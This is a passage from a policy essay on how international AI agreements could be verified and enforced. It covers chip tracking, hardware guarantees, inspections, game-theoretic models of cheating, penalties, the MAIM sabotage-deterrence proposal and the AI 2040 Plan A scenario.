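The chips could also carry the checking equipment. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a tamper-resistant processor, attached to an AI chip, that reports what the chip has done or blocks forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers could build it into new chips or fit it to existing ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proving what a chip has run without revealing the code or data still requires research and development.

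Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Suppose each of these people has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, independently of the others. A project known to 300 people would have a 95% chance of exposure within the year, while one known to 30 would have a 26% chance. A government that chooses its staff carefully and punishes leaks would lower both figures.

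| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Feasible, but needs an agreement | Chips sold before it began |
| On-site inspection | The number and identity of chips | Feasible, but needs an agreement | Exposes secrets |
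| Logs and reruns | What declared chips did | Small pilots | Work missing from the logs |
| Current sensors | Training on known chips | Experiments | Incomplete recordings |
| Guarantee processors | What a chip did, or tried to do | Research and development | Hidden flaws, and older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |

### The price of unfinished tools

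The pilots are still small. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* described the company's project to rerun work from a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting these tools because it builds them, but Cankaya, who also works in the field, writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the work is at a very early stage and lacks people, money and coordination.

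The surveys are more definite about the order in which tools could arrive than about dates. Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower schemes to need little preparation, while states could probably get round the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that builders could expand a basic hardware scheme fairly quickly but would need longer to provide a high degree of assurance. Their illustrative cost for security equipment is an extra 5% to 10% on the price of a chip. For a data centre with $10 billion worth of chips, that would be $500 million to $1 billion.

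Going without the equipment could cost more. A pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David in Somerville, 2026), whose author says he is not an expert. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot be sure the chips are being used as agreed. A developer would then lose the revenue from its existing models as well as the next one, and few governments would accept that except in an emergency. Better verification tools make an agreement cheaper because they let data centres keep serving customers.

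### How early detection removes the motive to cheat

Aarne and Petrie model two powers that have already agreed to limit AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and a discovered breach starts an open race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth w, while losing it and suffering a disaster are both worth 0. If p is the chance of disaster and f is the chance that the first side to cheat wins a race that avoids disaster, cheating is worth

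w × (1 − p) × f

Suppose winning is worth 2, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the other side notices cheating almost at once, the race is roughly even, so the cheater's chance of winning, f, is 50%. Cheating is then worth 0.8 (2 × 0.8 × 0.5), less than keeping the agreement. If the cheater can secretly build a large enough lead to raise f to 90%, cheating is worth 1.44. Cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement when f is above 62.5%.

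| Value of winning, w | Chance of disaster, p | Cheating pays only if the first to cheat wins more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 20% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | never pays |
| 3 | 20% | 42% |

The first row is Aarne and Petrie's own example, and they find it plausible that monitoring could keep a cheat's chances below 74%. In the last row, even instant detection is not enough, because verification can remove a cheat's head start but can't lower the value of an even race, which is already 1.2.

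In the second row, suppose each month of secret work adds four percentage points to the cheater's 50% chance of winning. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about three months. Detection also doesn't have to be certain. If early discovery leaves the cheater with a 50% chance of winning and late discovery leaves it with a 90% chance, a 69% chance of early discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. As in the formula for repeated games, monitoring only has to be fast enough to remove the gain from cheating.

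Aarne and Petrie admit that their model treats defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe, which most governments would dispute. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even point in the second row would fall from 62.5% to about 56%, leaving less time to detect a breach. The model also assumes that both sides start level. With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would do better by racing, and would keep to the agreement only if it put the chance of disaster above about 17%.

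Chips that block forbidden work can make an agreement less stable than chips that only report it. If one state finds a way around the block while its rival's chips remain locked, the first state may gain a large lead very quickly. If the chips only report, the rival can respond at once. However, both sides then have large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a breakdown could lead to a particularly fast race. Aarne and Petrie do not choose between the two designs.

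### When inspection helps an attacker

Even a state that intends to keep its word may refuse inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so rival states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

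They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had grounds for its fears, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had placed spies on UN inspection teams there.

Inspecting a data centre with military uses would also reveal information that an enemy could use. To count the chips, inspectors would need to see the halls, the power supply and the cooling, and an enemy could use that information to choose what to bomb or sabotage. To check what the chips are computing, inspectors might need to see which targets a military model is trained to detect and which pictures it gets wrong. If an inspector managed to copy the model, the inspector's side would gain the results of years of work.

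Suppose a verified agreement is worth 10 to a state, and the state would lose 300 from a successful attack on its military data centres. If inspections raise the chance of such an attack by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 6 and the state accepts them. If they raise it by 5 points, the expected loss is 15 and the state refuses, but its rival cannot tell whether it refused for this reason or because it is a cheat.

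*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why AI agreements are hard to verify. Inspections have to be more intrusive when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and they are more dangerous to allow when the technology is integrated into a state's other military and economic activities. Both conditions apply to AI data centres. Checking the AI inside drones and missiles would be harder still, and in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for such devices.

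### Proving less, but proving it well

Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while keeping everything else secret.

A system of this kind could use fingerprints, short strings of characters that change if the underlying data change but reveal almost nothing about the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record traffic on the cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world for later checks. The inspecting state would pick some fingerprints at random. The operator would then send the matching code and data to a small data centre that both sides guard, like the one Harack and colleagues suggest. Computers there would rerun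 the work and report only whether it matched the declaration and obeyed the rules.

The inspectors would never see the model, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. A state might suspect its rival of building in a secret way to read the data or fake the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their answers differ. Each side could also build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make the casing hard to open. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also looks at how the two countries could develop tools that both trust.

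Limited disclosure protects information about what a data centre computes better than information about where it is. This hardly matters for large sites, which satellites can already see, but declaring a secret military site reveals its location, the most valuable fact about it. To protect such sites, states could let each side keep a small number of uninspected chips, too few to train a forbidden model in a reasonable time. However, the safe number would shrink as developers learned to train models with less compute.

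### What chip counts miss

The table shows roughly how long training would take if each H100 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

| Operations in the training run | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10^26 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
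| 10^24 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed the highest limit, and would probably be found first. A site of 1,000 chips, which satellites can easily miss, would need a month to exceed the lowest.

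Better algorithms can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, a model that once took 10^27 operations would take 10^25, and a site of 10,000 chips could train it in a month. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller sites. New methods that spread training over distant sites or consumer chips would make the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones does.

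A developer could follow a rule that allows chips to run existing models but not to train new ones, and still prepare the next advance by running thousands of copies of a permitted model to design better algorithms. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into checking such rules, although checking a limit on training is probably harder.

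A limit could apply to what a model can do instead of how much compute produced it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested that perplexity might be the key to coordinating a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so a better model has a lower score. A limit on perplexity would still apply if a better algorithm let a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the chips. But developers would have to submit their best models for measurement, and satellites cannot show whether a developer has withheld a better one. Later training can also make a model more useful or more dangerous without improving its perplexity.

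Most of these checks don't work for models that anyone can download. A state that secretly adapts one can skip the most expensive stage of training. The draft treaty limits such further training to 10^23 operations, which 100 chips in a shipping container could carry out in a month. Registering chips would not let anyone recall a released model, so an agreement would also have to govern which models developers may release. Control over chips would still limit how many copies a state could run at once.

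## What would make breaking an agreement too costly?

Inspectors who discover a secret training run will not deter the next one unless the discovery costs the cheat something. A party does worse by cheating than by keeping its word when

q × r × L > G

Here G is what a party would gain by cheating, and L is what it would lose from the penalty. The chance that the others find the breach in time is q, and the chance that they then impose the penalty is r.

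Suppose a secret advance is worth 30 to a state, its rivals have an 80% chance of finding it in time, and a full trade embargo would do 100 worth of damage. If the state thinks its rivals are 50% likely to impose the embargo once they find the advance, its expected loss from cheating is 40, which exceeds the gain of 30, so it keeps its word. At 30%, the expected loss falls to 24, and it cheats.

The rivals decide whether to punish after the breach, when they can no longer prevent it. If they would lose 60 from the embargo and gain only 25, they will probably only protest, and the cheat can work this out in advance. With a milder penalty, the cheat might lose 50 and the punishers only 5. If they are 90% likely to impose it, the cheat's expected loss is 36, which is enough to deter cheating. The milder penalty works better because the threat is easier to believe.

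### The available penalties

| Penalty | Who acts | How fast | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one's own restraint | Every other party | Days or weeks | Against a party that expects to win an open race |
| Cutting off chips or cloud access | Countries that make chips or host data centres | At once for rented computing, months or years for chips | Against a state with its own chip industry or large stocks |
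| Trade measures | Governments with large markets | Weeks or months | Against an economy that can retaliate |
| Loss of shared benefits | Whoever pays or supplies them | At the next instalment | Against the leader, which is the one paying |
| Forfeited deposits | A neutral holder | Days, if nobody disputes the breach | Against a party that values winning above any deposit it could afford |
| Domestic fines and licences | National regulators and courts | Days to suspend a licence, years to collect a contested fine | Against a project that the government runs or protects |
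| Hardware that stops working | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes to weeks | Against older chips, or chips whose owner has broken the lock |

The threat to answer cheating by ending one's own restraint needs no institution and is usually believable. In the earlier example of a race where a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 400, a state whose rival races gets minus 40 by racing too and minus 60 by holding back, so it will retaliate. But if a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1,000, the state gets minus 160 by racing too and minus 150 by holding back, so the threat is not believable. A cheat that understood the danger would not race in that case either, but one that believed its AI was safe could race and count on its rival to hold back out of fear.

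A deposit doesn't depend on someone who may be reluctant to punish, because a neutral holder loses nothing by handing the money over. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by cheating and has an 80% chance of being caught. A deposit of more than $12.5 billion would deter it if it were sure to lose the deposit when caught. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion for a company with annual turnover four times that of Anthropic's latest quarter. A regulator that can suspend a licence has more power than one that can only issue fines, because it can stop the company from using what it gained. Neither fines nor deposits would deter a company that expected to gain trillions by cheating.

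The penalty could also be built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed operating licence. If each bloc issued licences for the others' chips, it could disable much of its rivals' computing power, and states that were behind could use the threat of doing so to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. But a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could blackmail the others by threatening not to renew their licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that no chip shuts down unless all of them refuse it. That prevents blackmail, but it also lets any of those states escape the penalty by licensing its own chips.

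### Punishing the reckless or rewarding the careful

Parties can also reward those who behave safely. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues compare rewards and punishments in a model where developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. As in the laboratory race, unsafe developers move faster but risk losing everything if they win. In this model, the probability of that loss is p. Safe developers move one step per round and pay for their precautions.

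Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and winning alone by safe development is worth 100, ignoring the small income from each round. Two safe developers then get 50 each. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and, because it reaches the prize sooner, gets 150 × (1 − p). Two unsafe developers get 75 × (1 − p) each.

If p is below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so speed is better for both. Above 33%, both would earn more if both were safe. But when half of the possible opponents are unsafe, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p), which is higher until p reaches 78%. So between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards being unsafe, even though they would all be better off if they were all safe. Copying the rival's last move helps in many repeated games but not in this one, because one unsafe round gives a lead that wins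 the race.

Han and colleagues then add safe developers that punish or reward. A punisher slows an unsafe rival in the next round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but also loses some speed. A rewarder slows itself to speed up a safe rival, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. The table shows how often developers end up unsafe when each intervention changes the rival's speed by one step and slows the developer that intervenes by one step.

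| Chance that an unsafe winner loses everything | Better for both | Unsafe, with punishers present | Unsafe, with rewarders present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unsafe | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | Safe | 34% | 90% |
| 90% | Safe | 0% | 0% |

Punishment can improve safety even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it is severe enough to bring both to a halt, safe behaviour prevails throughout the range from 33% to 78%. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver, and rewarders tend to die out because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none does better. Rewards beat punishment only when they are large and very efficient, for example when a developer gives up 1.5 steps so that its partner gains three.

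In the model, punishment does harm when the risk is low and punishing burdens the punisher only slightly but the target heavily. Punishers then gain such an advantage that they drive out fast developers, even where p is below 33% and everyone would gain from speed. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and strong sanctions once there is good evidence that it is high.

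In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also reduced each developer's payoff by 100, speed would be better for both only when p was below about 14%, instead of 33%. When accidents harm others too, penalties would suppress less innovation that is harmless, so the case for waiting before imposing them is weaker for the most dangerous AI work than for ordinary products.

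### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state could also threaten to wreck a rival's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

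The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack brings nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, states would instead attack preventively, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and treating missile strikes on data centres as a last resort.

The threat of sabotage deters only under certain conditions. Each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and to damage it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. The two sides also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. And the warning signs must appear early enough for sabotage to stop the system from being built. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies this last assumption as central. The institute favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

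**Unclear red lines.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI progress has no trigger as obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation, is a usable red line. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

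The line Hendrycks and Khoja draw between assisted and autonomous AI research is clear in principle but hard to detect in practice. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a rival's intelligence service would struggle to tell when assisted research had become autonomous. Critics also warn that autonomous research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if it proved too fast.

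AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily. This is a fair answer for training the largest models, but it is weaker once a model exists, because its developer can copy it to several sites, and destroying one site leaves the others running.

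**Escalation.** A state might attack too early because its intelligence was wrong, and the victim might treat the attack as the start of a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a graduated set of responses, keep talking and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they alarm rivals. But a developer that left its models open to sabotage by a rival state would also make them easier for criminals to steal.

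Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage would only destroy the project, starting it is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 80% likely to succeed. If the state would also lose another 100 in a wider conflict, a 40% chance is enough to deter it. The threat of sabotage therefore deters most when it risks the escalation that everyone wants to avoid.

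Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend money on defences, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This is an argument that MAIM could delay a rival, and sabotage has caused delays before. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

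Other researchers would rather reduce the gain from cheating, G, than threaten a larger loss. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that a rival that reached AGI first would not gain an overwhelming advantage. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to bomb its rivals. This approach requires no agreement, but it would fail if superintelligence could overwhelm any defence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

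### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China ban runaway automated research, open their AI research to each other and reach superintelligence around 2040. The deal would give each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained how in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips would need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Each country would also build its new data centres near the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival's troops could then seize them with less risk of a world war than a missile strike on Virginia would carry.

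The threat is necessary because Plan A lets both countries keep adding computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion in AI capabilities about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A penalty that arrived a few days late would be useless, and the cheating country could copy its best models elsewhere before losing its machines.

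Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would stop the punishment, because a country that destroyed the cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own. By 2040 that would mean losing most of its economy, including factories and robots. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the agreement would leave each side's older chips out of reach and America has far more of them. After mutual destruction, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of America's.

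Kokotajlo wants the penalty to hurt both sides, so that nobody uses it over a tariff dispute. For lesser disagreements, governments would rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure. But the more the penalty hurts the side imposing it, the more danger that side must tolerate before using it. Suppose a forbidden American project might cause a disaster that would do China 400 units of harm, and destroying the data centres would do China 120. China should destroy them only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 30%, so a project with a 20% risk would go ahead. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might break the deal because it expects the others not to impose the penalty, but thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several more years to study the risks.

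Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then ruin two economies before anyone could intervene. Its other suggestion, to limit new chips and let software advance slowly, looks safer in this respect. If the deal failed, the rivals would need years to build the capacity to race at full speed. However, nobody can destroy an algorithm once people know it. Kokotajlo considers this second option reasonable but prefers progress that states can reverse.

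### What two treaties could enforce

The Montreal Protocol shows how a penalty can become stronger as more countries join. Its members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out could still make CFCs, but they risked losing more suppliers and customers as membership grew.

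Suppose a country saves $10 million by staying out of a treaty but would lose $40 million if the whole world stopped trading with it in the affected goods. If members refuse to trade those goods with non-members, the country should join once members account for more than a quarter of that trade. Each new member increases the pressure on the countries still outside, and punishing them costs members less because fewer are left. The Montreal Protocol passed this point early because the United States and the European Community, which made most of the world's CFCs, were members from the start. Every country had joined by 2009.

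Members of the Montreal Protocol also dealt with a breach by a powerful country. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for giving up CFCs. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international funding depend on its progress, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. The penalty was modest, but it came with funding that Russia needed.

North Korea was much weaker than Russia, yet the rules against nuclear weapons didn't stop it from building them. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor that made its plutonium, but a war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. After North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the UN Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none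 until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

The UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's main exports in 2017, by which time the country had tested six nuclear bombs. China, which accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's trade, did not want the government on its border to collapse. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. China's willingness to keep trading with North Korea mattered more than the near-universal membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

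For an AI agreement, too, the consent of the main chip suppliers would matter more than the number of members. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together deny advanced chips to almost any other country. If China stayed out, it could supply others as its chip industry improved, and the members' penalties would mostly affect countries that depended on the West. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Such a coalition could easily punish outsiders but would find it much harder to punish either of its leaders.

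### Who could punish the strongest party?

In late 2026 the United States is the strongest party. It has the leading developers and most of the chips, and it would fund shared benefits rather than receive them. The leader fears a return to open racing least, because it is the most likely to win. China could withhold rare earths, but that would do little to slow an American AI laboratory.

If the United States broke an agreement, Taiwan could stop supplying it with chips, and the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that make them. But both would risk their own security, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and the Netherlands belongs to a military alliance that the United States leads. The EU could close its market, but that would not affect a forbidden model that a company used only inside its American laboratory.

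American regulators and courts could punish an American company without fear of foreign retaliation, but they are less reliable against their own government. By late 2026 Anthropic had won only one of its two cases over the Pentagon's measures. The government could probably make an even stronger national security claim to protect a secret military project, which judges might never hear about.

Other states can reliably punish the state leading in AI only if it gives them the means in advance, such as a deposit, a data centre abroad or a key to its chips. The leader has some reason to do this if it fears a race and cannot otherwise get its rivals to hold back. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Weaker states would do better to demand real control early, while they still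 have the military and economic power to bargain. If they settle for the promise and the leader later invents a weapon that nobody thought to prohibit, they may no longer be able to make the leader stop.
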